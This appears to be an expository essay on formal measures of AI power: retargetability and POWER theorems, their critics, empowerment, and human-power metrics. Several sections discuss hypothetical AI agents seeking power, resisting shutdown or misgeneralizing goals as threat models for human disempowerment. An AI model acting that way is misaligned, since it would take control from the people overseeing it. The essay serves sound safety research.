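Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. It is n-fold retargetable if n permutations do this for each such setting, the new settings are all allowed, and no two of them are the same. If k settings in an orbit favour A, they produce nk different settings that favour B, so at least n times as many settings in the orbit favour B as favour A.

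In the Pac-Man table, an agent that picks the most valuable outcome is 2-fold retargetable from death to fruit. Two settings favour death. Swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's turns each of them into a setting that favours that fruit, so twice as many settings favour a fruit as favour death. With 99 ways to survive instead of two, 99 times as many settings would favour surviving as dying.

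Many procedures qualify, and some of them have no sensible goal:

| How the agent decides | Retargetable from death to fruit? |
|---|---|
| It picks the outcome with the highest value | Yes |
| It picks one of the three outcomes at random | Yes, trivially, since it never favours death |
| It reads a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise | Yes |
| It always dies | No |

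The theorem also applies to an agent that always picks the least valuable outcome, because swapping two values changes which outcome is worst. So the theorem isn't specifically about rationality, and it doesn't show that an agent wants power. An agent that picks at random ends up alive more often because it is alive in two of the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli describe such choices as power-seeking because the larger set of outcomes is typically available only to an agent that keeps its options open.

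### What is permuted in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The player starts on a platform and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump.

If the rewards depend only on the first action, an agent that takes the action with the highest reward is 4-fold retargetable away from "down", so at least four times as many reward settings favour one of the other actions as favour "down". The same is true of an agent that learns the rewards by trial and error.

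Suppose instead that rewards depend on later outcomes, and that every action except "down" is fatal. Most settings then favour "down", because it leads to more outcomes. The majority has reversed, although the game and the set of actions are the same. Before counting permutations, we have to choose whether to permute rewards for actions or for outcomes, and that choice is another part of the goal distribution.

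In this game, far more screens are possible after 1,000 steps if the player has left the first room than if the player has stayed. If each screen has its own reward and the agent achieves the best one, the reward settings that make it leave outnumber those that make it stay by about the same ratio. Turner and Tadepalli prove this, their main result for the game, for an agent that can find the best screen by exhaustive search.

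Their account of learning algorithms is less formal. They consider rewards that add up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets a player holds at the end. DQN, an early method for training neural networks on Atari games, didn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of item values would make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stayed in the first room for a key, exchanging the values of key and sword would make it go for the sword. (If it can finish with both items, a perfect agent would leave whichever is worth more, since all the values are positive.)

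Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. This is plausible, since people want systems that can do whichever task they assign. But the fact that people can retarget a system towards many outcomes doesn't mean they are equally likely to choose each one.

### From "most" to "likely"

Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that "most" gives equal weight to every member of an orbit, and that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. Weighting the members equally is therefore a prior. The theorems hold for every orbit, but they don't give a probability until someone assigns weights to the orbit's members.

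The n in n-fold retargetability indicates how uneven these weights must be to reverse the conclusion. If at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A, then A can be more likely than B only if the settings that favour A are, on average, more than n times as likely as those that favour B. In the Pac-Man table, each setting that favours death would have to be more than twice as likely as the others. With 99 ways to survive, it would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

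A large n therefore protects the conclusion against a slight bias in how people choose goals, but not much against a deliberate choice. If a designer wants a robot to stop when someone presses a button, the relevant reward functions could easily be thousands of times as likely as their random rearrangements. Most rearrangements of a real reward function resemble the patternless functions in the no-free-lunch argument, and nobody would write them.

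### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad separates three increasingly strong claims about power-seeking. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with many goals. The second is that many agents will pursue them. The third, which an argument for catastrophe needs, is that many agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law.

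The theorems can partly accommodate this example, since a reward function is meant to cover everything an agent cares about. Someone with scruples gives a low reward to states that follow a robbery, and the optimal policy reflects this. But a permutation may move that low reward to the states that follow a walk in the park. Counting permutations therefore treats ordinary values as no more likely than values that make no sense.

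Thorstad also argues that the shutdown result supports the wrong part of the argument. It helps to explain why an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but not why an agent would want to disempower humanity. An agent could seek POWER for other reasons, such as saving whales. The conjecture about accumulating resources might explain why an agent would want to disempower humanity, but Thorstad finds little support for it. One reason, from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, is that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

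This is a good objection to using the theorems as evidence for catastrophe. But shutdown avoidance would still be a serious problem if it occurred in real systems, because people need to be able to correct an AI system that has the wrong goal, even if that goal has nothing to do with disempowering them.

#### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad's most direct objection to counting permutations uses the environment with two rooms. Suppose an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3, the two states in the left room 2 each, the two in the right room 1 each, and the three remaining states 0. It will shut itself down. If we rearrange these eight rewards at random, shutdown is strictly the best long-run outcome in only about 19% of cases. But the agent acts on its original rewards, so the other 81% of cases have no effect on what it does.

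The count is informative only if the agent could easily have had those other values. Thorstad doubts this for a capable agent that learns about human values in reasonably well-chosen training environments, so such an agent's wish to shut down need not be luck.

To show that current systems understand such matters, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies, and when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), had already answered this type of argument by arguing that an AI might know what people want and still act on a different goal. GPT-4o's answer shows that it can recognise the problem, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do while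 carrying out a task.

Training sometimes produces wrong goals. Thorstad mentions an agent that was trained to open chests but learned to collect keys, and then ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue to some degree, but sees no good evidence that they will become severe enough for an agent to disempower humanity.

An agent that overvalues keys differs greatly from one with randomly permuted values. The key-seeking agent learned to value keys because they had been useful for opening chests. Predicting which errors will occur requires knowing how training turns experience into goals, and counting permutations leaves this out. This omission weakens the case for expecting power-seeking, but it doesn't show that the errors will be harmless. Training on many tasks might similarly lead an agent to value resources and survival because they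 had been useful.

### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney explicitly states the assumption that lets him go from "most" to "likely". His random agents maximise expected utility, and he assumes that every permutation of a utility function is equally likely, so whatever holds for most permutations is also likely to hold for a random agent.

Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries an agent can get in them. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. An agent has "room to spare" if it could also get every lottery that differs slightly from the ones in question.

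| What the first situation offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the second |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the second offers, and more | More often than not |
| Every lottery that the second offers, with room to spare | Always, apart from cases with zero probability |
| A copy of the second's lotteries, and possibly more | At least half the time |
| A copy of the second's lotteries, with room to spare | More often than not |

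The third result can't be strengthened, because giving an action an extra option doesn't always make most agents choose it. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two other lotteries. One has probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, the same as going up but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The other has probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The two preferences are equally likely, so half of all random agents go up even though going down offers more choice.

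These results support some familiar claims about what agents would want. Survival can't reduce an agent's options if the agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed. Free information can't reduce them either, because the agent can always ignore it. When one situation is strictly better than another, an agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

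The argument about survival assumes that staying alive and doing nothing is equivalent to being destroyed. If an agent cared about obeying an order to shut down, as designers might try to ensure, the two would differ and the comparison would no longer hold. Tarsney leaves such preferences about an agent's own conduct for future work, but suggests that, if we are truly ignorant, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

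#### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney's comparisons cover few real choices, since most involve trade-offs. They are more useful when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having such power is almost the best possible position under any utility function, so most agents that maximise expected utility would be tempted to seek it, unless doing so had serious downsides or their other prospects were already excellent. The results predict much less in a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can hope for this much control.

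One agent can have more power without another having less. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents with conflicting goals who won't defer to one another are more likely to compete for power. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet have a formal understanding of when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

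Tarsney's answer to Thorstad's 2024 paper is deliberately partial. He shows that power is useful in a general sense that doesn't depend on the details of the earlier theorems, but he considers it unclear whether aligning real AI systems will be hard. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Such a probability would be a good reason for concern if it came from evidence about how people will build the agent, but a symmetric distribution can't provide that evidence.

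### Turner's change of mind

In the dissertation, Turner presented the theorems as strong support for concern about AI. Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and thought it about 70% likely that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that a reward function doesn't necessarily describe the goals of the agent it trains. Rewards change a neural network during training, but the resulting agent won't necessarily try to maximise reward in new situations. A theorem about which policy is optimal for a reward function may therefore reveal little about the policy that training produces.

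Turner later agreed with a critic who had called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and said that not listening sooner was a serious error. By September 2024, Turner was also much less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI. Turner still finds the theorems interesting as results about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, and regards the 2022 version as more applicable to realistic agents because it doesn't require optimal policies. Applying the 2022 version to a trained system would require showing that changing the rewards in training changes the system's internal goals in a corresponding way. Turner and Tadepalli expected this of advanced systems, but labelled it speculation.

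## Empowerment, influence measured without naming a goal

POWER depends on a goal distribution, and the designer's choice of distribution can change which of two situations ranks higher. Empowerment avoids this choice because it is defined without goals, as the greatest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, introduced empowerment as a guide for animals and robots with no particular task. They point out that people seek money, chimpanzees seek status, and good Othello players seek positions with many available moves. Each lets an agent do more later if it wants to. Counting the available actions wouldn't capture this, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results at different times.

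### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible results, where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight results has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because its result is rarely surprising.

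The mutual information between an action and a result is the entropy of the result minus the average entropy that remains once we know the action. Suppose someone presses one of two buttons at random, and each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp 10% of the time. We have 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp is lit before we learn which button was pressed, and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing which lamp is lit also gives us 0.53 bits about the button.

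A channel is anything that links inputs to outputs by fixed probabilities, as these buttons and lamps do. Mutual information also depends on how often each input occurs, and it is zero if someone always presses the same button. The capacity of a channel is its highest mutual information across all input probabilities. Here the capacity is 0.53 bits, reached when both buttons are equally likely.

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a channel from an agent to itself. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is the agent's sensor reading after the last of them:

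empowerment = maximum over p of I(n actions; sensor reading n steps later).

Here I is mutual information, and p assigns a probability to each possible action sequence. Empowerment is a situation score, because the formula doesn't include the agent's actual behaviour.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so the mutual information between actions and result is the entropy of the result. That entropy is highest when all possible results are equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart, which is 3 bits for eight results and 0 for one.

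### The calculation chooses the weights

Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same perceived result, so the agent has no control. If we change the result of one action, an agent that chose all 100 equally often would produce the new result 1% of the time and convey 0.08 bits. An agent that chose the changed action half the time would convey 1 bit, which is the capacity. Adding a million more actions with the same result as the 99 unchanged ones wouldn't change the capacity.

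Anyone who averages over goals has to choose the weights on those goals and defend them. Empowerment is instead calculated separately for each state, using the weights on actions that give the highest score there.

The standard method for finding these weights is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, describe:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
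2. Calculate the overall probability of each result.
3. For each sequence, calculate how distinctive its results are. This is the average of log₂ (probability of the result after this sequence ÷ overall probability of the result).
4. Multiply the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of this number, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimated capacity hardly changes.

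In the example with 100 actions, step 4 multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and each of the others by 100/99. Rescaling then already gives the answer, with probability 1/2 on the odd action and the rest shared among the other 99.

Noise makes the algorithm slower. Suppose one action leads left, another leads right, and a third leads to either side at random. The third action is useless for sending information, so the algorithm lowers its probability from 1/3 to 1/5 and then 1/9 over successive iterations. The mutual information rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and then 0.89 bits, approaching 1 bit. The number of action sequences is a more serious problem, since five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences.

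### Changing the sensor can reverse the ranking

Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment on an endless grid, where an agent can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits, everywhere. They then added a box that fills one cell:

| | Sensor shows the agent's position | Sensor also shows the box |
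|---|---|---|
| Box that can't move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box | The same |
| Box the agent can push | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |

An immovable box blocks some of the agent's paths. A box the agent can push adds as much as 1.86 bits of empowerment, but only if the agent can see it. The agent's actions have the same physical effects whether or not it sees the box.

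Changing an agent's sensor can also reverse the ranking of two environments. Suppose that, within the chosen horizon, an agent can reach any of 16 places in a yard. In a workshop, it can reach any of four places and also set a dial to any of eight positions. If its sensor shows only where it is, the yard scores 4 bits and the workshop 2. If the sensor also shows the dial, the workshop scores 5 bits and the yard still scores 4.

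In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv count a difference between the results of two actions only if the agent itself perceives it. They ask, for example, whether turning a page with the left hand has a different result from turning it with the right, since the same page is visible afterwards but the movements feel different. An agent that can make one of its own neurons fire, but never perceives any effect, gains no empowerment from it.

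This rule works well for an animal, whose sensors already exist. A robot's designer still has to choose its sensors, and Salge and colleagues suggest using this choice to steer behaviour. For example, a sensor that detects only location could make an empowerment-driven agent concentrate on moving around, so choosing a sensor is close to choosing what the agent pursues.

A sensor that shows too much can also cause trouble. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that an agent can gain any amount of empowerment from something it can set freely but that has no bearing on its task. For instance, a robot might gain control over a light switch and never find out whether a latch is open.

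### Horizon, resolution and feedback

The designer also has to choose the number of steps. In a 10 × 10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits and depended only on the walls next to the agent. An agent in the middle of a small closed room can therefore score the same as one in an open field. With ten steps the range was 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze tended to score highest.

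A long enough horizon would let the agent reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. Every state also gets the same score if a sensor records every past action, since each action sequence then produces a different sensor reading. POWER had this problem in the example of the student who records every action on a blog.

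Empowerment can be infinite when quantities are continuous, because an exact real number can carry unlimited information. Rounding fixes this but can make empowerment differ between positions that are otherwise alike. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a uniform line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to a whole number. From 1.0, one step in either direction still rounds to 1, so the agent has no empowerment. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it has 1 bit of empowerment.

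Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, instead add a little random noise, which limits how finely the agent can distinguish results. Anyone using this method must then also choose how much noise to add.

The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two buttons turns a lamp on and which turns it off, and the agent sees the coin before it presses a button. An open-loop agent has no control over the lamp, because each button turns it on half the time. A closed-loop agent, which can react to the coin, has 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most cases, but recent work often includes it. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), for example, uses the capacity of a channel from closed-loop policies to outcomes.

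Empowerment also depends on whose knowledge the channel represents. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. If someone buys a lottery ticket after a secret draw, their objective empowerment over winning is 1 bit, because some available ticket wins and the others lose, but their subjective empowerment is 0, because every ticket seems equally likely to win. Turner and colleagues changed POWER to handle the same example.

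### Where empowerment and POWER agree

The two measures give the same ranking in the simplest case, where an agent can move in one step to any of n permanent outcomes. With independent uniform rewards, the scores are:

| Outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 16/17 |
| n | log₂ n bits | n/(n + 1) |

Both scores rise with n, but empowerment has no upper limit, while POWER approaches 1. They can therefore rank a gamble and a certain option differently, because additional outcomes keep adding bits after they have stopped adding much to the best available reward. Suppose an agent can have either three outcomes for certain or an even chance of one outcome or 16. The gamble has the higher average empowerment, at 2 bits compared with 1.58, but the lower average POWER, at 0.72 compared with 0.75.

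The measures can also disagree when the agent has only partial control. Tarsney's two situations are a good test because they have the same POWER under independent uniform rewards. In one, the agent can rule out any one of four outcomes, and in the other, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2.

Their empowerment differs. If the agent uses its four options equally often, all four outcomes are equally likely in both situations, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which outcome the agent ruled out leaves three equally likely ones, or 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Ruling out an outcome therefore gives 0.415 bits of empowerment, and favouring one gives exactly half as much, 0.208 bits.

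So empowerment ranks the situations in the order that suits easily pleased agents, which is the reverse of the order that suits agents who are hard to please. A measure can therefore favour some kinds of goals over others even if its definition doesn't refer to goals.

### Turner and colleagues' counterexamples

Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that empowerment gives wrong results in some simple environments. They describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is even.

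Empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. One example is a hub with two side rooms, each leading straight back to the hub. An agent starting at the hub can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is always in the hub, so its empowerment is 0. With independent uniform rewards, however, the hub's POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

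Their second objection concerns control over the path as well as its end. Suppose an agent first visits one of two black rooms and then stays forever in one of two red rooms. In environment B, each black room leads to its own red room. In environment C, the agent can choose either red room from either black room. In both environments, the agent can be in either of two rooms after each step, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon.

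But an agent in C can pick the better black room and then the better red room, while an agent in B may have to give up one to get the other. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, the starting state has a POWER of 0.67 in C and 0.62 in B.

These objections hold for the usual version of empowerment, but not for every version. Klyubin and colleagues had already said in 2005 that one could replace the final sensor reading with the whole sequence of readings. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity between actions and the paths that policies produce. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop measure of this kind. When the output is the whole path, environment B still scores 1 bit, but C scores 2 bits because it has four possible paths.

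Using whole paths makes empowerment sensitive to choices along the way, but it removes the contrast that the box experiment showed. On the endless grid, an agent's path reveals each of its five actions, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible paths from every cell. Every cell therefore scores 11.6 bits, whether or not it is next to a box the agent can push.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) instead measures how much an agent's choice of policy reveals about its state at a random stopping time. The discount factor determines how late that time tends to be. If the agent can stop after any step, the hub has an empowerment of 1/(1 + γ) bits, which falls towards 1/2 as γ approaches 1. This solves the problem with even and odd steps. It doesn't separate B from C, though, because an observer sees only one room, so both environments still score 1 bit.

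### Behaviour driven by empowerment

Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. The taxi can move, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off, and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, equivalent to a choice among roughly 5 to 16 distinct results. It rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination.

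The program had no information that the taxi's job was to deliver passengers. The places where the taxi could pick up or drop off a passenger scored highly because doing so is an additional way to change the state. These states also matter for the job partly because a drop-off in this world works only at the right destination.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, tested whether something like empowerment helps agents learn. Their agents had to find their way through rooms, doors and keys, and got a reward only for completing the whole task. One agent got an additional reward when knowing its action made the next observation easier to predict. A curious agent got one for observations that its model found hard to compress, and a baseline agent got neither. The table gives the average number of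 steps to success over ten training runs, with failed runs counted as ten million:

| Task | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Locked door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Key in a corridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

The empowerment-inspired reward beat the baseline by a wide margin in the first task and a narrow one in the third. In the second, the differences between the agents weren't statistically significant. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that seeking control encourages exploration, but curiosity did as well or better in two of the three tasks.

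It is also an indirect test, because the additional reward depends on the actions the agent actually takes and is not maximised over other ways of acting. *Scaling Empowered Agents* calls this kind of quantity "effective empowerment" and the maximum "potential empowerment". *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses effective empowerment, averaged over the states that a language model agent encounters under its own policy, so two agents in the same environment can have different scores.

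### Other agents as noise

If several agents affect the same sensor reading, the definition of empowerment has to include what the others do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats the other agents' actions as noise in each agent's channel. Each agent has a limited budget for its actions, and an algorithm adjusts all the agents' action probabilities until no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own probabilities.

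The first simulation had two pendulums with an elastic link between their tips. Each agent could turn one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually got its pendulum upright and held the weaker agent's back. When they were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright. If the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent needed much less strength to get its pendulum upright.

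They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, almost all ended up heading the same way. When each agent maximised its empowerment over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

In 2019, Henry Charlesworth and a colleague simulated agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach, and the agents flocked together in the same direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. That is likely, but the two simulations also used different actions and calculated the score differently.

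This version adds the assumption that the other agents, whose actions are the source of noise in the calculation, spread those actions to convey as much information as possible about themselves. In the simulation, each agent instead takes the action that leads towards higher empowerment. An agent's score therefore describes its control against hypothetical neighbours that behave differently from the simulated ones.

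### Control per unit of energy

Ordinary empowerment counts a result equally however much energy it takes to produce. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose empowerment per joule, the most information an agent's actions can carry for each unit of energy they are expected to use. The maximisation then gives less weight to actions that use more energy.

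Dividing empowerment by energy use can change which of two machines ranks higher. Suppose robot A can produce 16 results and uses 8 joules for any of them, while robot B can produce four results and uses 2 joules. A has more empowerment, at 4 bits compared with 2, but B has more per joule, at 1 bit compared with 0.5. If we also count 6 joules that each robot uses just to stay switched on, A leads again, with 0.29 bits per joule compared with 0.25.

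Takahashi and Hayashi therefore ask researchers to report the idle energy separately, along with the horizon, the resolution and what the energy figure includes. They also recommend reporting how empowerment grows with the energy budget, because a single ratio can mislead when some actions use almost no energy. They present the results as comparisons within a stated benchmark, not as a universal scale.

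## Measuring human power by the goals a person could attain

Empowerment counts every result someone can bring about, including results that nobody would want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead measure a person's power by how well the person could attain each goal on a list of possible goals. They need this measure because they want AI systems to preserve and increase people's power. As with POWER, using it doesn't require knowing which goal the person actually has.

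A goal here is a set of states that count as success, such as all the states in which the person is at home. The person's capability for a goal is 1 if the goal is already satisfied. Otherwise it is the discounted probability that they would attain the goal if they pursued it. If someone has an 80% chance of getting home, and it takes three steps, their capability with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58. This measure uses a model of how people really act, including their mistakes, whereas POWER assumes the best possible policy.

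The capabilities combine into one number:

individual power = log₂ Σ (capability for goal g)^ζ.

The sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1. Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain, and none of the others, has log₂ k bits of power.

### What the axioms require

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Neutrality means that power depends only on the capabilities, not on which goals they belong to. Power must rise continuously with each capability, and if two situations give the same capability for a goal, that goal must not affect which situation ranks higher. Together these axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. Another axiom requires that adding an unreachable goal leave power unchanged, so a capability of 0 must add 0 to the sum.

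Heitzig and Potham also require a preference for reliable attainment. If someone's capabilities for two goals change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, their power must rise. When each capability is raised to the exponent ζ, the sum rises from 0.50 to 0.52 with ζ = 2 but stays at 1 with ζ = 1, so ζ must be above 1. The sixth axiom, which concerns delays, requires that multiplying every capability by the same factor not change the ranking of two situations. Only raising capabilities to a fixed exponent satisfies this.

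The logarithm comes from the last axiom, which covers a life that splits into two independent parts. If someone can attain either of two goals in one part and any of four in the other, they can attain eight combinations. Their power is then 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

A plain mean of the capabilities would break two of these rules, because unreachable goals would lower it and moving capability towards the more likely goal would leave it unchanged.

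### An example with four goals

Suppose the list has four goals, and the table shows someone's capability for each in four situations:

| Situation | Capabilities | Mean | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain goal | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four uncertain goals | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.68 bits | −0.64 bits |
| A choice of two coin tosses | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
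| Two certain goals | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last two rows come from an earlier version of the measure. Heitzig and Potham (2025) used that version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* to explain why they prefer reliability. Each coin toss leads to one of two goals, so the person can choose the pair but not which goal they get.

With ζ = 1, power ranks situations exactly as the mean does, as long as the list of goals stays the same. With ζ = 2, being certain to attain one goal gives a person more power than having a 40% chance of attaining each of four goals. The ranking of these two situations reverses at about ζ = 1.51. The axioms allow any ζ above 1, so they permit both rankings.

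(Heitzig and Potham also require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps power from being negative. The table leaves out this already satisfied goal. Including it would add 1 to each sum without changing any ranking.)

They recommend ζ = 2, mainly for reasons of symmetry. Someone who can choose any of four outcomes has 2 bits of power. If each outcome instead occurs with probability 1/4 whatever the person does, they have −2 bits at ζ = 2. This symmetry is neat but not a strong reason for the choice. Someone with no influence over a completely predictable world scores 0, so two equally helpless people get different scores when one of them faces more uncertainty.

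The choice of ζ also affects what an AI system would do. Suppose someone picks the right one of two options 95% of the time, and makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. Under Heitzig and Potham's model of these mistakes, a robot maximising this person's power would offer about 18 options at ζ = 2, and the person would pick the right one 53% of the time. At ζ = 1.1, it would offer about 180, and the person would pick the right one 10% of the time.

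### A robot that doesn't know the goal

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested the earlier version in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the cell they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which cell this was, and the list of goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour without knowledge of the person's goal, though the list contained exactly the kind of goal the person had.

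When several people are involved, a robot must also decide how to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham choose a formula that strongly favours the less powerful. With the standard setting in their 2025 version, no gain for one person can make up for another falling to 0 bits of power if both start with 1 bit.

### From attainment to empowerment

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connect individual power to empowerment through goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows. It measures how much an observer learns about the person's goal from seeing the path. The observer starts with equal probabilities for all N goals, so goal revelation can't exceed log₂ N bits.

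They prove that

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor is a number calculated from individual power. Suppose no path satisfies two goals, and an observer guesses the person's goal by looking at which one the path satisfied. If people usually attain what they pursue, this guess is usually right, so the path must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns the rate of wrong guesses into a minimum amount of information:

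floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^(individual power)/N.

Here e is the highest error rate consistent with the person's power, and h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The floor is 0 if e is at least the error rate of random guessing.

Directed information measures how much a person's actions help predict what happens next. It sums, over all steps, the information that the actions so far give about the next state, given the states so far. Mutual information also counts the person's reactions. If a fair coin lands and someone then presses a button to match it, the mutual information between the press and the coin is 1 bit, but the directed information from the press to the coin is 0 because the press had no effect on how the coin landed.

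A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so revelation can't exceed directed information. The two are equal if the person's goal and the states so far determine every action. If the person also does some things at random, those actions add directed information unrelated to the goal. Empowerment is at least as high as directed information because it takes the maximum over all ways of acting, including ways that no one pursuing a goal would choose.

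The earlier example of two buttons, each of which lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp otherwise, illustrates these steps. If someone wants a particular lamp lit and presses its button, the observer guesses correctly 90% of the time. With ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Revelation, directed information and empowerment are also 0.53 bits. Individual power is 0.85 bits, so it can exceed empowerment, although the floor cannot.

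### Influence over things that no goal concerns

The chain holds in only one direction, because high empowerment doesn't guarantee that anyone can attain a goal. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person starts in a hub with four rooms and has three steps. Each goal is to enter one of the rooms. There are also seven switches, which have no bearing on any goal. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

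| Robot's choice | Possible paths | Empowerment | Revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 8³ = 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Rooms open | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | All four |

If the switches work, at each step the person can flip any of the seven or wait. If the rooms are open, they can enter any room at any of the three steps, or never enter one. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches, although the person could then get nothing they might want. Adding switches or steps can make the robot's preference arbitrarily strong.

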